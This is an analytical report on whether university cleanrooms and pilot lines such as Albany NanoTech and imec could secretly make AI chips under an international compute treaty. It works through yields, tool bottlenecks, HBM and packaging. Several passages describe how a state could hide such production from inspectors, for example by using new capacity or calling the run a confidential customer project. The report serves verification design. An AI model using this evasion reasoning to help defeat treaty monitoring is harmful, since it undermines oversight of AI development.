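# Could University Cleanrooms, Research Institutes and Pilot Lines Hide Chip Production?

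## Why research facilities matter to an agreement on AI chips

AI chips are processors specialised for training and running artificial intelligence systems. Researchers worried about where AI is heading have proposed several international agreements that would limit the number of these chips, or at least require states to account for them. They focus on chips because a chip is a physical object that someone has to make, ship and plug in, whereas anyone can copy software and a computation leaves little for an outsider to see. Harack, Trager and colleagues argue on these grounds in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states can put verifiable controls on hardware more easily than on data or algorithms.

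Commercial plants make nearly all AI chips today, so inspectors would start there. But universities, state institutes, national laboratories and pilot lines also have advanced chipmaking tools and people who know how to run them. These are all research facilities, meaning that their declared purpose is research, development or prototyping. The question is whether a state could use one of them to make a significant number of AI chips that it should have reported but didn't.

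*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a complete draft agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. Any group of connected chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be kept in a declared, monitored building (the H100 was the most advanced AI chip that Nvidia, the dominant designer, sold in 2024). A technical body would track each new chip from fabrication to installation and halt production wherever it could not track the chips. A governing council could also cap yearly output to prevent any party from stockpiling chips and then leaving the agreement.

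The number of undeclared chips that would matter depends on the limit an agreement sets. The draft bans training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that make up training. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about two years to reach that limit; on the same assumptions, a thousand would need about twelve days. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, assumed in a rough calculation of inspection costs that a serious violation would take 10,000 to 100,000 chips running for a year. By one estimate, Nvidia shipped 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024, so 10,000 would be less than one per cent of that year's shipments. The number of chips needed also falls over time. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, cite an estimate that training methods become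 about three times more efficient each year, so training that required 10,000 H100s in 2022 would require only about 1,000 two years later. A research facility could therefore be worth inspecting even if it were tiny by commercial standards.

### How a chip is made

Chipmaking has three stages: design, fabrication and packaging. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), explains that in the design stage engineers draw the circuit for one particular node. A node is a process generation, such as 7 nm or 5 nm; a smaller number means denser transistors, though it no longer measures any length on the chip. The plant gives the designers a process design kit, which contains the information they need to design for its process and check the result. A leading AI chip takes a year or longer to design. Because each design is tied to a process, a state that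 wanted to make chips secretly would need a design that suits the equipment and recipe it has.

Fabrication starts with a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon, usually 300 mm across. The plant deposits a layer of material on the wafer and coats it with a light-sensitive chemical called photoresist. A lithography machine shines ultraviolet light through a photomask, which works like a stencil, and developing the resist opens a pattern of gaps in it. Etching removes the material under the gaps. The plant then washes off the remaining resist and repeats the process with another layer. In between, machines implant atoms that change how the silicon conducts, polish the surface flat and clean it. The first rounds form the transistors, and later rounds build the metal wiring above them. The sequence takes hundreds of steps, and the whole wafer goes through them together, so a plant can make trillions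 of transistors at once.

Lithography largely determines how fine a chip's pattern can be. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines for advanced work use light with a wavelength of 193 nm, and extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nm. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes EUV machines.

A finished wafer carries many copies of the same chip, called dies. The wafer usually goes to a different site, which cuts it up, tests the dies and encases those that work. Ordinary casing is not enough for most AI chips, which need advanced packaging to join several dies closely enough to work as one device. In the H100, for example, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC mounts the processor together with six stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), each made of memory dies with vertical connections running through the silicon. To produce an AI accelerator, a plant that can make the processor also needs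 HBM, which only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make, and someone able to package the parts together.

Dust, a machine drifting out of calibration or a slightly wrong temperature can ruin a die at any of those hundreds of steps. The share of dies that work is called the yield. Engineers call each wafer that enters a line a wafer start, and they measure capacity in wafer starts per month or per year. The number of good dies a line produces is the number of wafer starts times the dies on each wafer times the yield.

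A fab is a factory that makes chips on wafers for sale or use. A pilot line is a connected set of the same kinds of tools, on which engineers develop a process and prove it before a fab adopts it. Many of the wafers that go through a pilot line never become chips. A full-flow wafer goes through every step and comes out with finished chips, whereas a short-loop wafer goes through only the few steps that engineers want to test. For example, they may etch a wafer to see whether a new recipe leaves clean edges, and they no longer need the wafer once they have measured the edges. A laboratory may therefore buy a great many wafers and truthfully report that it produced almost no chips, but a verifier cannot confirm that report from purchase records alone.

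### What a research facility has, and what it lacks

A state building a secret fab from nothing would have to put up a large building with a heavy power supply, order machines from a few manufacturers, arrange regular deliveries of specialised gases and chemicals, and recruit engineers from a limited pool. Somebody could notice any of these steps. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), a catalogue of possible controls, puts surveillance for new fab construction at the top of its measures on chip manufacturing.

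Much of that evidence is weaker at a research facility. The building has stood for years, its purpose is well known, and it already has the tools and the pipes and exhaust treatment they need. Suppliers deliver gases every week, the staff already know how to run the machines, and a new engineer wouldn't seem unusual. Satellites and other methods that don't need the inspected state's cooperation can confirm that the facility exists, but a verifier has to get inside or see the records to learn what its wafers become.

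A research facility's most valuable asset may be its accepted reason to buy more equipment. A laboratory that works on the next generation of chips is expected to want the newest machines, sometimes before any factory does. This exposes a weakness in the draft by Scher and colleagues, which requires the governing council to agree before AI chip manufacturing equipment moves between parties but lets equipment for other advanced chips move freely between them. The same fabrication processes make both kinds of chip, as Scher and colleagues point out with the example of smartphone chips. One machine might therefore fall under either rule, and the annex that would have to decide between them has not been written. A laboratory that had never made an AI chip would have a fair claim to the looser rule.

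Research facilities usually lack duplicate tools, a stable process and production volume. A fab runs groups of identical machines, so when one breaks down, the wafers go to another. A research line may have only one machine of a given type. Each wafer has to return to the same lithography tool for layer after layer and compete with other users' experiments for time on it. If the tool breaks down, all of that work stops.

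A more fundamental obstacle to making chips in a research facility is that the process keeps changing. Engineers at a production fab fix a recipe and then spend months finding out what makes dies fail, whereas a researcher's job is to change the recipe. A chip designer can hardly rely on a design kit for a process that may be different next month. Low volume makes this worse, because engineers raise yield by studying defects over many wafers, and they learn slowly on a line that processes few.

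A state could overcome some of these limits by buying a second lithography tool, stopping experiments and keeping the production process fixed. Poor economics would not necessarily stop it either. Scher and Thiergart warn against confusing what companies do to save money with what a government can do, and they assume adversaries who might spend billions of dollars on secretly breaking an agreement. A yield that would bankrupt a manufacturer might be acceptable to a ministry that wants five thousand chips at any price. The limits on memory and advanced packaging are harder to get around, because few firms supply them and a treaty of this kind would monitor those firms too.

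### Production, procurement and development

A research facility could help a state exceed its declared total in three ways, and different evidence would expose each one.

A research facility could make the chips itself. This is the role people tend to imagine, and the only one to which all the weaknesses just described fully apply. Production needs full-flow wafers in quantity, photomasks for a real product, and access to memory and packaging. It also leaves the most evidence for an inspector to find, since somebody has to carry finished dies out of the building.

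The facility could instead acquire tools for another site. It would order machines, spare parts or chemicals in its own name, and some of them would end up in a plant that the state has not declared. This works even if the facility's own line is slow or has a poor yield, because that line never has to run a product wafer. The signs of such procurement are a machine missing from its documented location, or deliveries too large for the work that the laboratory can show.

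A research facility could also develop the process and train the people, then leave the manufacturing to others. Pilot lines openly exist to do this. Much of the work needs only short-loop wafers, and only recipes and engineers have to leave the building. An agreement that caps the number of chips does not forbid learning how to make them, so development may break no rule until a fab somewhere starts production. Scher and Thiergart, however, propose tracking key personnel. They estimate that hundreds to thousands of experts are able to contribute to frontier AI development, chip design or fabrication, and they think a state would find it very hard to build advanced production without them.

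One institution can take on more than one of these roles, and development will often come first. A laboratory's size matters far more for production, where its own tools limit output, than for procurement or development, where the limit is the capacity of the site it helps. A small laboratory that could never make a thousand AI chips might still help a plant that makes a hundred thousand start sooner.

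### Existing judgements on covert production

The literature on verification starts from the view that secret chip production would be hard. Scher and Thiergart write that covertly building a chip supply chain "appears very difficult", and that international rules and whistleblower programmes together may be enough to detect an attempt. By their count, fewer than 20 facilities fabricate cutting-edge AI chips, and the supply chain is narrow enough to track critical items such as EUV machines. They expect this tracking could probably prevent covert production for years, depending on how much it covers and whether other ways of making chips become viable.

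That is a reasonable expectation rather than a finding. The remark about difficulty is a short note in a table of possible measures. The feasibility ratings in the same table assume political will on the scale of the American response to the September 11 attacks, and Scher and Thiergart say they have low confidence in most of these ratings.

More recently, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) also argue in *How to Catch a GPU* that covert fabs cannot produce frontier AI chips today, because such a plant is too complex and large to build covertly, and that this will probably remain true in the coming years. They expect covert fabs to become feasible as the computing power needed for a violation falls, though still easier to find than the hidden data centres that would matter at the same threshold. Their argument applies only partly to a research facility, which has already been built openly but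 would still face the obstacles of complexity and scale if it tried to mass-produce chips.

Baker imagines a treaty under which states report every cutting-edge AI chip and every machine that makes such chips, and asks how a state could still produce chips in secret. It could declare all its machines but under-report the chips they make, keep undeclared machines inside a declared fab, or run an undeclared fab. He lists ways to detect each of these, with several layers of checks, and tentatively considers the whole system highly reliable. He offers it as a demonstration that verification could work, not as a policy proposal.

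A research line does not fit neatly into this scheme. If the state has declared the line and reported that it makes no AI chips, then secret production there is under-reporting. The checks on wafers and shipments that Baker proposes for fabs would apply, but only if someone had classed the line as a fab. If the state has left the line off the list because research is not production, the line becomes an undeclared fab at a known site, and a search for secret construction will not detect it. Procurement would supply the machines for one of the two hidden routes. Development falls outside all three until the first chips are made.

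Neither Baker's appendix on chip accounts nor the passages on chip production in Scher and Thiergart mention research lines. Baker reasons in a footnote that no secret production can exist if states report truthfully on "all sites containing chip-making machines", on the machines there and on their output. Read literally, that includes a university cleanroom with one old lithography tool. But his reporting duty covers only machines that make cutting-edge AI chips, and the routine inspections of chipmaking apply mainly to cutting-edge fabs. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues covers more facilities, those "producing or potentially producing" AI chips, and leaves the definition to an annex. If the annex defines "potentially" by what the tools are capable of, the more advanced pilot lines would be monitored from the first day, but hardly any research facility would be monitored if the definition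 depends on what the owner intends.

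## Albany NanoTech: how many AI chips a pilot line could make

If inspectors judged research facilities by their tools, the Albany NanoTech Complex in New York State would be among the first they wanted to see. NY Creates, the non-profit organisation that runs the complex, publishes the capacity of its pilot line, which makes it possible to estimate how many AI chips such a line could make. Albany does its research openly and is only an example here. Much the same calculation would apply to a facility elsewhere with similar equipment.

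NY Creates' *Infrastructure and Capabilities* lists 100,000 square feet of cleanroom (about 9,300 square metres) and a full set of 300 mm tools for developing 7 to 5 nm processes. The lithography machines use mid-ultraviolet light, EUV, and 193 nm immersion, a form of DUV with water between the lens and the wafer. The pilot line runs around the clock and can start more than 10,000 full-flow wafers a year, or more than 40,000 short-loop wafers. NY Creates also makes chips to customers' own designs on an established 65 nm process.

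The Center for Economic Growth, a regional business group, gives a larger cleanroom area of 140,000 square feet in *Advanced Electronics and Manufacturing 2024* (2024), along with 300 toolsets and laboratories for measurement and 3D packaging. Several companies do their own research at the site, including IBM and the toolmakers Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron (LaPedus, *U.S. Opens R&D Center For EUV Lithography*).

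About 3,000 scientists, engineers and other staff from companies, government and universities work at the complex, according to NY Creates' *Q1 Update 2026 Annual Review* (2026). *Analyzing Elon Musk's TeraFab*, a Tom's Hardware assessment of a chip plant that Musk has proposed, reports that TSMC employs about the same number at the first phase of its Arizona fab, which can start 20,000 wafers a month. Albany therefore has about as many workers as that phase for about a twenty-fourth of the wafers, so an inspector could learn very little from counting the cars outside.

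Albany's equipment is also getting more advanced. *Albany chip research center opens after its first wafer runs* (Fingerlakes1.com, a local news site, 30 November 2026) reports that engineers had put the first wafers through a new ASML scanner, the TWINSCAN EXE:5200B. This High-NA EUV scanner has optics with a higher numerical aperture, which can focus finer features. New York State is paying $1 billion towards the $10 billion programme behind it, and companies are paying the rest. The scanner's first large components had reached Albany in July, when the governor announced their arrival in *Albany Nanotech Receives Advanced Equipment* (EIN Presswire). At the end of November, engineers still had to finish qualifying the scanner for use.

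Today's AI chips don't need a High-NA scanner. Most of them are made with versions of TSMC's 5 nm process, according to the notes on a draft treaty that accompany the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Albany already had standard EUV machines in 2025.

### What the 10,000 wafers are

NY Creates gives the capacity of the whole pilot line as 10,000 full-flow wafers a year but does not specify a node, so this is not a 5 nm capacity. The process it offers for customers' designs is 65 nm, a much older generation that needs fewer steps. A 5 nm wafer would return to the same tools more often and take more of their time. If it took twice as much tool time as the wafers behind the published figure, the line could finish only about 5,000 a year. The calculation below first assumes that all 10,000 are 5 nm wafers carrying AI chips, which gives something close to an upper bound for the line as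 NY Creates describes it. A state could raise that bound by buying more tools.

The two capacities also imply that an average short-loop wafer uses about a quarter as much of the line's capacity as a full-flow wafer. A line that switched from experiments to production would therefore need fewer wafers, perhaps 10,000 a year instead of 40,000. An inspector looking for a rise in wafer purchases would miss the switch.

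A fab with the tools to develop a 5 nm process still has to make the process work. Developing a new leading-edge process takes five years or more, according to Tom's Hardware. A company can license a transistor design, but its engineers still have to combine hundreds of steps into one flow and adjust each step so that it doesn't damage what earlier steps produced. They have to do this in a development fab and cannot buy the result. They then have to turn the process into a design kit.

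Albany is well suited to this work, but its published capacity is not evidence that anyone there has a finished 5 nm process with a design kit. A state in a hurry could use an established 65 nm process instead, but a 65 nm die holds only a small fraction of the transistors that fit on a 5 nm die of the same size. The state would need many more dies and much more electricity for the same computing power.

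### From wafers to working dies

The H100 makes a convenient test case because draft agreements use it as their unit. Its performance figures in AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a widely read scenario of AI progress, imply a processor die of about 814 mm². That is very large for a chip, and few fit on a wafer. Engineers often estimate the number with this formula:

dies per wafer ≈ π(d/2)²/S − πd/√(2S)

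Here d is the wafer's diameter and S is the die's area. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area. The second subtracts the dies lost at the edge, where rectangular dies don't fit entirely on the round wafer. For a 300 mm wafer and an 814 mm² die, the first term is about 87 and the second about 23, which leaves 63 whole dies.

Some of the 63 will have defects. The simplest model of yield assumes that fatal defects land at random across the wafer and that a single one ruins a die:

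yield = e^(−AD)

A is the area of the die in square centimetres, here 8.14, and D is the average number of fatal defects per square centimetre. The exponent makes yield very sensitive to D when the die is large. With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, the average die has 0.8 defects and about 44 per cent of dies have none, so a wafer gives about 28 good ones. With 0.5 defects per square centimetre, the average die has four and fewer than 2 per cent have none, so a wafer gives about one good die. Both densities are assumptions. The lower one represents a mature process and the higher one a process that engineers are still struggling with, which is the more natural guess for a research line.

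On these assumptions, 10,000 wafers would produce about 280,000 flawless dies with the mature process and about 11,000 with the poor one. If only 1,000 wafers a year were available, the totals would be 28,000 and 1,100. The difference in defect density changes the number of flawless dies by a factor of 26, compared with a factor of 10 for using the whole line rather than a tenth of it.

However, a manufacturer can still use some flawed dies. An AI processor consists largely of many copies of the same computing unit, so the manufacturer can switch off a faulty copy and sell the chip as a slightly slower one. Nvidia does something similar with memory. According to IAPS, the two common forms of the H100 have only five of their six HBM stacks enabled.

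A small extension of the yield model gives an estimate of this effect. Suppose that repeated units take up three-quarters of the die, that the chip can do without two of them, and that each defect there disables one unit. A defect in the remaining quarter still ruins the die. The share of usable dies then rises from 44 to about 80 per cent at 0.1 defects per square centimetre, and from under 2 to about 15 per cent at 0.5.

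| Full-flow wafers a year | Defects per cm² | Flawless dies | Usable dies, allowing two faulty units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 280,000 | 500,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 11,000 | 94,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 28,000 | 50,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 1,100 | 9,400 |

Accepting imperfect dies less than doubles the output of the good process but multiplies the output of the bad one almost ninefold. A government that only wants computing power has no reason to reject a slower chip, so a verifier who estimated a research line's output from its share of perfect dies could greatly underestimate it. Tom's Hardware also assumes a yield of 80 per cent for large logic dies at a new manufacturer. Without salvage, a die of this size would need fewer than 0.03 defects per square centimetre to reach that yield.

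Smaller dies would help in much the same way. A wafer holds about 143 dies of 400 mm², and with 0.5 defects per square centimetre, about 19 would be flawless. Two such dies have nearly the area of an H100 processor, so the wafer would yield the equivalent of nine or ten large dies instead of one. But someone would then have to join the smaller dies in a package.

All these figures leave out failures that are not random. An etching step that goes slightly too deep across a wafer can ruin every die on it, however many spare units the dies have. Such mistakes are especially likely while a process is still changing. The lowest figure in the table is therefore not a lower bound, and a line could easily spend a year producing no working AI chips.

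### Which tools would run out first

The EUV scanner is the rarest and most expensive machine on the line, but a short calculation suggests that it would not be what limits production. The number of wafers a tool can handle in a year is the hours it works, times the wafers it processes per hour, divided by the number of times each wafer has to go through it. A scanner that exposes 100 wafers an hour, works for 60 per cent of the year and prints 15 layers on each wafer could handle about 35,000 wafers a year. These are round, illustrative numbers, not the specifications of a particular machine, but the estimate would have to be more than three times too high before the scanner limited the line to fewer than 10,000 wafers a year. If experiments took up four-fifths of its time, it could still handle 7,000.

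Output per scanner looks much lower in a working fab. Tom's Hardware estimates that a 3 nm-class fab starting 20,000 to 30,000 wafers a month needs 80 to 100 scanners, counting both DUV and EUV. That is about 250 to 300 wafers per scanner per month, or 3,000 to 3,600 a year. The average is lower because a wafer goes through lithography for every patterned layer, and many of those layers use DUV. At this rate, 10,000 wafers a year would occupy about three scanners in total, if they were the right kinds and were kept busy. Albany would probably run short of time on its DUV machines before its EUV machines.

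Etching and deposition probably limit output even more. The same fab needs hundreds of etching tools, hundreds of deposition tools and more than 100 tools for measurement and inspection, because these tend to work more slowly than a scanner and different materials require different tools. Suppose one etching chamber takes ten minutes per wafer, runs for 60 per cent of the year and is the only one suited to five steps in the process. It could serve about 6,300 wafers a year, less than a fifth of what the scanner could handle. If researchers kept half the chamber's time, it could serve only about 3,150.

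Measurement causes a similar problem. Once a process is stable, engineers can check a sample of wafers and trust the rest. On an unstable process they have to check wafers much more often, so a research line needs more measurement per wafer. It also has fewer measurement tools.

Breakdowns reduce output further when a line has no duplicate tools. If a process depends on 30 tools without duplicates, and each works 95 per cent of the time, all 30 will be working at once only about a fifth of the time. Output wouldn't fall to a fifth, because wafers can wait for a repair while other tools keep running. But queues would grow, and each chip would take longer to finish.

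NY Creates must already have taken its own tools into account when it arrived at 10,000 wafers a year, but finding the bottleneck helps show what would happen if a state tried to make more. Albany's output works out to about 33 full-flow wafers a year for each of its 300 toolsets. A leading-edge fab of the size that Tom's Hardware describes has perhaps one or two thousand tools and makes four to ten times as many wafers per tool. The gap arises partly because companies reserve some of Albany's tools for their own research, and partly because the mix of tools is uneven, so some sit idle while wafers wait for others. A state that ended the research and bought a few more etching and deposition tools might therefore increase output substantially without buying another scanner. EUV machines are the easiest tools to track, but tracking them alone would not show that a research line was turning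 into a factory.

### Memory and packaging

A working processor die cannot train AI models without memory. An H100 contains one processor die and five stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), according to the think tank IFP. Albany's 11,000 flawless dies in the pessimistic case would therefore need 55,000 stacks, and 280,000 dies would need 1.4 million. Even Nvidia could not simply order more HBM in late 2025, when it was perhaps the tightest limit on AI chip production, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware.

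Memory also needs its own manufacturing process, which a line built for processors would have to develop. Tom's Hardware reports that Bernstein analysts expect Musk's plant to need about 15.8 million HBM wafers for 22.4 million wafers of graphics processors. The estimate is for Nvidia's later Rubin Ultra chip, so the ratio for an H100 would differ. If it were similar, 10,000 processor wafers would require about 7,000 memory wafers.

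How serious an obstacle that is depends on the state. A modern memory fab starts 100,000 to 200,000 wafers a month, so 7,000 would be less than three days' production. A state with a large memory manufacturer on its territory might try to divert that many, and inspectors would need accurate accounts of HBM to notice. A state without one would have to buy the stacks from foreign companies already monitored under the treaty, draw on a stockpile from before the agreement, or design a chip around ordinary memory and accept much lower performance. The draft treaty notes in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* propose recognising AI chips partly by their large HBM capacity, which would not identify a chip with ordinary memory.

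Packaging is easier to improvise at a small scale. In an H100, the processor and memory sit on an interposer, a piece of silicon that carries the wiring between them. An interposer needs much coarser patterns than a processor, so a line that can make 65 nm chips could probably make one. Assembling the package takes other equipment, and Albany has laboratories for 3D packaging. To package 1,100 processors in a year, those laboratories would have to complete about three a day, which is plausible for skilled staff working on prototypes. Packaging 11,000 would mean completing 30 a day, and packaging 280,000 would mean almost 770 a day.

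At the highest of these rates, a state would need a packaging factory. Tom's Hardware estimates that one phase of such a factory costs $2 billion to $3.5 billion. The factory would be a second site with its own deliveries and workers, and wafers or dies would have to travel between the two. Packaging therefore limits the optimistic estimates much more than the pessimistic ones. A facility that made only about a thousand good dies a year might never have to send them elsewhere for packaging.

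### How large the output would be

Albany falls further short of a commercial fab in output than in cleanroom space. A leading-edge fab phase starts about 20,000 wafers a month, or 240,000 a year, so 10,000 a year at Albany would be about 4 per cent of its output. Plant Services' *GlobalFoundries breaks ground on $10 billion semiconductor manufacturing facility in New York* describes a new production fab in nearby Malta with about 386,000 square feet of cleanroom. Albany has between a quarter and somewhat over a third of that, depending on the count. Judging a research line by the size of its building in a satellite image would therefore overstate how much it could produce.

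A new Chinese 7 nm line would be closer to Albany in scale. In April 2026 the chip manufacturer SMIC was the only Chinese company that could make 7 nm chips, according to TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Moves to Block Chip Tool Shipments to China* (2026), which draws on reporting by Reuters. A second company, Huali, was aiming to start 7 nm production at several thousand wafers a month by the end of the year. If it met that target, its line would make several times as many wafers as Albany, whose 10,000 a year is about 830 a month. Huali was reportedly developing the process at a Shanghai fab for which its website listed only 28 and 22 nm, which suggests that the published node can be out of date at commercial fabs too.

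Albany's share of the world's AI chips would be small. Epoch AI estimated global AI computing capacity at 20.2 million H100-equivalents on 31 March 2026. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, measured in 8-bit operations per second. The 280,000 flawless dies would add about 1.4 per cent to that capacity if they all became H100s, and 11,000 would add about 0.05 per cent. Global capacity is also growing quickly. Broadcom shipped Google processors equal to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

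Hidden production on this scale would be unimportant to the balance of the industry, but it would also be impossible to find by comparing totals. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* puts the uncertainty in most of its estimates at about 1.5 times in either direction, which could conceal many years of Albany's output. Inspectors would have to count chips one by one, as the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues proposes.

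A state with few chips of its own could have obtained as many by smuggling as Albany might produce in a year with a mature 5 nm process. By Epoch AI's count, about 10 per cent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in China. Part of it came through smugglers, who Epoch AI estimates moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into the country by the end of 2025. An agreement that tracked every commercial chip would close off much of that supply and make domestic production more attractive than it is now.

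Treaty limits are far lower than any of these industrial figures. Running the calculation in reverse gives the number of wafers a facility would need to process to produce a given number of flawless H100 dies.

| H100s | Why the number matters | Wafers at 0.1 defects per cm² | Wafers at 0.5 defects per cm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Largest unmonitored cluster in the draft by Scher and colleagues | 1 | 15 |
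| 1,000 | Reaches the draft's training limit in about twelve days | 36 | 930 |
| 10,000 | Lower end of Baker's assumption about a serious violation | 360 | 9,300 |
| 100,000 | Upper end of Baker's assumption | 3,600 | 93,000 |

One wafer from a mature process would yield enough chips to exceed the cluster limit, and even the poor process would need only 15 wafers. No plausible inspection of wafer deliveries could rule out the use of so few at a facility that uses tens of thousands a year. Wafer accounts become useful for larger numbers of chips. To make 1,000 chips with the poor process, Albany would have to give up about a tenth of its full-flow capacity, and its researchers would probably notice. Making 10,000 would take almost all of that capacity.

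Koopmanschap and Barten argue that controls on fabs weaken as the limit on computing power falls, while controls on chips hold up better, and they recommend tracking manufacturing equipment as well. Albany's capacity suggests roughly where fab controls start to weaken. If just 100,000 chips were enough for a serious violation, a line with the poor process would need more than nine years to make them using its entire capacity, though salvaging imperfect dies could cut that to a little over a year.

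## imec: the most advanced tools, used in front of many partners

imec, a non-profit research centre in Leuven, Belgium, is buying some of the same equipment as Albany, including a High-NA scanner. It makes a useful second case because so many outsiders work there. If the Belgian government tried to use the line to make AI chips in secret, it would have to do so near engineers from rival chipmakers, toolmakers and materials suppliers.

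imec employs more than 6,500 people, according to imec's *Annual and sustainability report 2025* (2026). Its partners include TSMC, Samsung and Intel, whose engineers "work side by side" in its cleanrooms although the companies compete. imec counts more than 600 industry partners in all.

These companies share a line because research several process generations ahead is too expensive and risky for any of them alone. In imec's main programmes, several companies pay for the same research and share the results, before they compete over products. A company can also pay for a separate project with imec alone. Toolmakers often contribute machines and expertise, and in return learn how their machines perform alongside everyone else's. CNA's *Belgium's imec secures rare ASML High NA EUV tool* describes imec as the place where chip firms make sure their next tools work together. Joint research brings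 in most of imec's revenue, which imec (2026) put at €1.034 billion for 2024. Governments provide part of the rest, particularly for new equipment.

### The NanoIC pilot line

imec's current expansion is called NanoIC, a pilot line for chips beyond the 2 nm node. It costs €2.5 billion, of which CNA reports that €1.4 billion is public money. The European Union and six countries contribute, and so do companies such as ASML. In February 2026 imec opened a 2,000 m² cleanroom extension for the line, as *Optics.org* reported in *imec opens NanoIC pilot line to drive innovation in sub-2 nm SoC* (2026), which gives imec's total cleanroom space as over 12,000 m². That total must include an older line, because imec's *Infrastructure* lists 8,000 m² for 300 mm wafers and another 5,200 m² for 200 mm wafers. The advanced part is therefore about as large as Albany's cleanroom.

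NanoIC will add more than 100 tools over five years, split between Leuven and partner institutes in France, Germany, Finland, Romania and Ireland. imec expects to install almost 100 of them in its own line. The trade publication All About Industries reports that an automated connection to a new module, "Fab 4", will follow, and that the module should be ready by 2028. Fab 4 is presumably the 4,000 m² cleanroom that imec plans to build on the same campus.

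The $400 million High-NA scanner reached Leuven in March 2026, and imec expected to have it fully qualified by the fourth quarter. It is not especially well suited to making large AI processors. Tom's Hardware's *Intel surpasses one million High-NA EUV wafers processed* (2026) explains that it exposes an area of 26 by 16.5 mm at a time, half that of a standard EUV scanner. A processor the size of the H100 would need two exposures, aligned precisely enough for the wires to connect across the boundary. This stitching also slows the scanner from 175 wafers an hour to 125. A state that wanted to make such processors quickly would do better with a standard EUV scanner. imec has worked with EUV since 2006, when the first demonstration tool arrived, and its agreement with ASML covers the company's whole product range.

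NanoIC may help a would-be producer more by making the process stable. It will run baseline flows, standard process sequences that let partners test one change at a time. imec expects these flows to be much more mature than typical research flows, with better repeatability and fewer defects. It also issues design kits for them, but these are early-stage kits for exploring a future node, so a state would still have to turn the flow into a process that could make a complete AI processor.

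### How many wafers imec could process

imec does offer to manufacture chips in small numbers. In a leaflet on product development, imec sets the limit at 1,000 wafers a year. A thousand wafers from a good 5 nm process could carry tens of thousands of AI processors, but imec's offer concerns its 200 mm line. Each of those wafers has less than half the area of a 300 mm wafer, and the line makes speciality devices such as sensors, optical components and tiny mechanical parts, with transistors of the 90 and 130 nm generations. Customers who need more have the process transferred to an outside foundry, a fab that makes chips for other companies.

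imec appears to publish the floor area and equipment of its 300 mm line, but not its wafer capacity. If the line handled as many full-flow wafers per square metre as Albany's, it could process roughly 9,000 to 11,000 a year. Floor area is a poor guide to output, so this is only a guess at the order of magnitude. At that rate, the 930 wafers needed to make 1,000 H100-sized processors with an immature process would use about a tenth of a year's capacity, as at Albany.

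### What the partners would notice

Those 930 wafers would displace other work. Companies pay imec for learning cycles, in which engineers process some wafers, measure them, change the recipe and try again. A partner whose wafers came back late would ask questions within weeks. But delays are common on a research line, so imec could blame a broken etching tool or the slow installation of a new machine. Partners might accept the loss of a tenth of the capacity as a bad quarter. A run of 10,000 processors would take nearly the whole line for a year, and imec could not satisfy every partner with excuses for that long.

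The expansion weakens this check. If dozens of new tools arrive and imec uses part of the added capacity for a secret programme, the partners' wafers may come back as quickly as before. The partners would have reason to complain only if they knew how much faster the work should have become. A verifier would need to know the capacity of the new tools and which programmes were using them.

Partners would notice much sooner if imec kept their engineers out. An engineer whose badge stopped working would tell her employer the same day, and competing companies would soon discover that they had all been locked out. Excluding visitors from a single room would attract less attention, because imec already runs projects for individual companies, and rivals can't expect to see each other's work.

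Even engineers who kept their access might see little. Wafers in a modern 300 mm line travel in closed pods that usually hold 25, so 930 wafers would fit in fewer than 40 pods that looked like all the others. Somebody who saw a finished wafer might notice that it had rows of large, identical dies instead of a test wafer's mixture of small structures. But imec also makes prototypes, and a visitor would have no right to ask whose they were. The partners could therefore notice lost capacity much more easily than they could find out what had replaced their work.

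imec's own process engineers would know more. They schedule the wafers and load the photomasks, and a complete AI processor needs dozens of masks that belong to no declared programme. If imec ordered the masks from an outside supplier, that company would also have a record of them. Some employees would probably understand what was happening before the first wafer was finished, though nobody can say how soon one of them would report it, or to whom. A manager could limit the number who knew by describing the work as a confidential customer project.

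Missing wafers would be harder to spot than unexplained masks, because wafers break or leave the site for legitimate reasons, such as analysis by partners. In The Brussels Times' *Leuven-based research center opens facility in Finland*, imec says it will make photonics wafers in Leuven and send them to a new laboratory near Helsinki for testing. Some wafers also arrive with circuits already on them, because imec adds new components to wafers from commercial foundries, so counting incoming blank wafers would miss these.

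Automation could make the accounts more reliable. As part of NanoIC, imec is connecting more instruments to central data storage and linking the wafer stores in different cleanrooms. Fewer people will handle each pod, but the system should record where it went. An inspector could compare those records with the masks in storage and the list of research programmes. Without such an inspection, a discrepancy might go unnoticed for months or indefinitely, particularly if the people running the secret programme could edit the records.

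### What ASML could see

imec depends on ASML, the sole maker of EUV scanners, for parts and expertise. ASML is also a research partner, and its engineers have a professional interest in what the scanners at Leuven are doing. If they continued to service the machines during a secret production run, they might notice the extra use.

ASML collects figures on how much customers use its machines. TechRadar's *Intel says it has already passed a million High-NA EUV wafers* reports ASML's count of more than 1.35 million wafers exposed on High-NA systems worldwide, with ten machines running at four customers. The count is evidence that ASML can total exposures, but not that it knows which chip each exposure printed.

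A secret run might not add many exposures. On the scanner figures assumed for Albany, 930 wafers would need about 14,000 exposures, which one machine could finish in under six days of operation, although the wafers would spend months going through the other steps. Nobody would notice six extra days of scanner use at a busy fab, but the increase could be large on a research scanner. Intel had put about 30,000 wafers through its first High-NA scanners by late February 2025, less than a year after assembling the first one, according to Tom's Hardware. An extra 14,000 exposures would stand out against that total.

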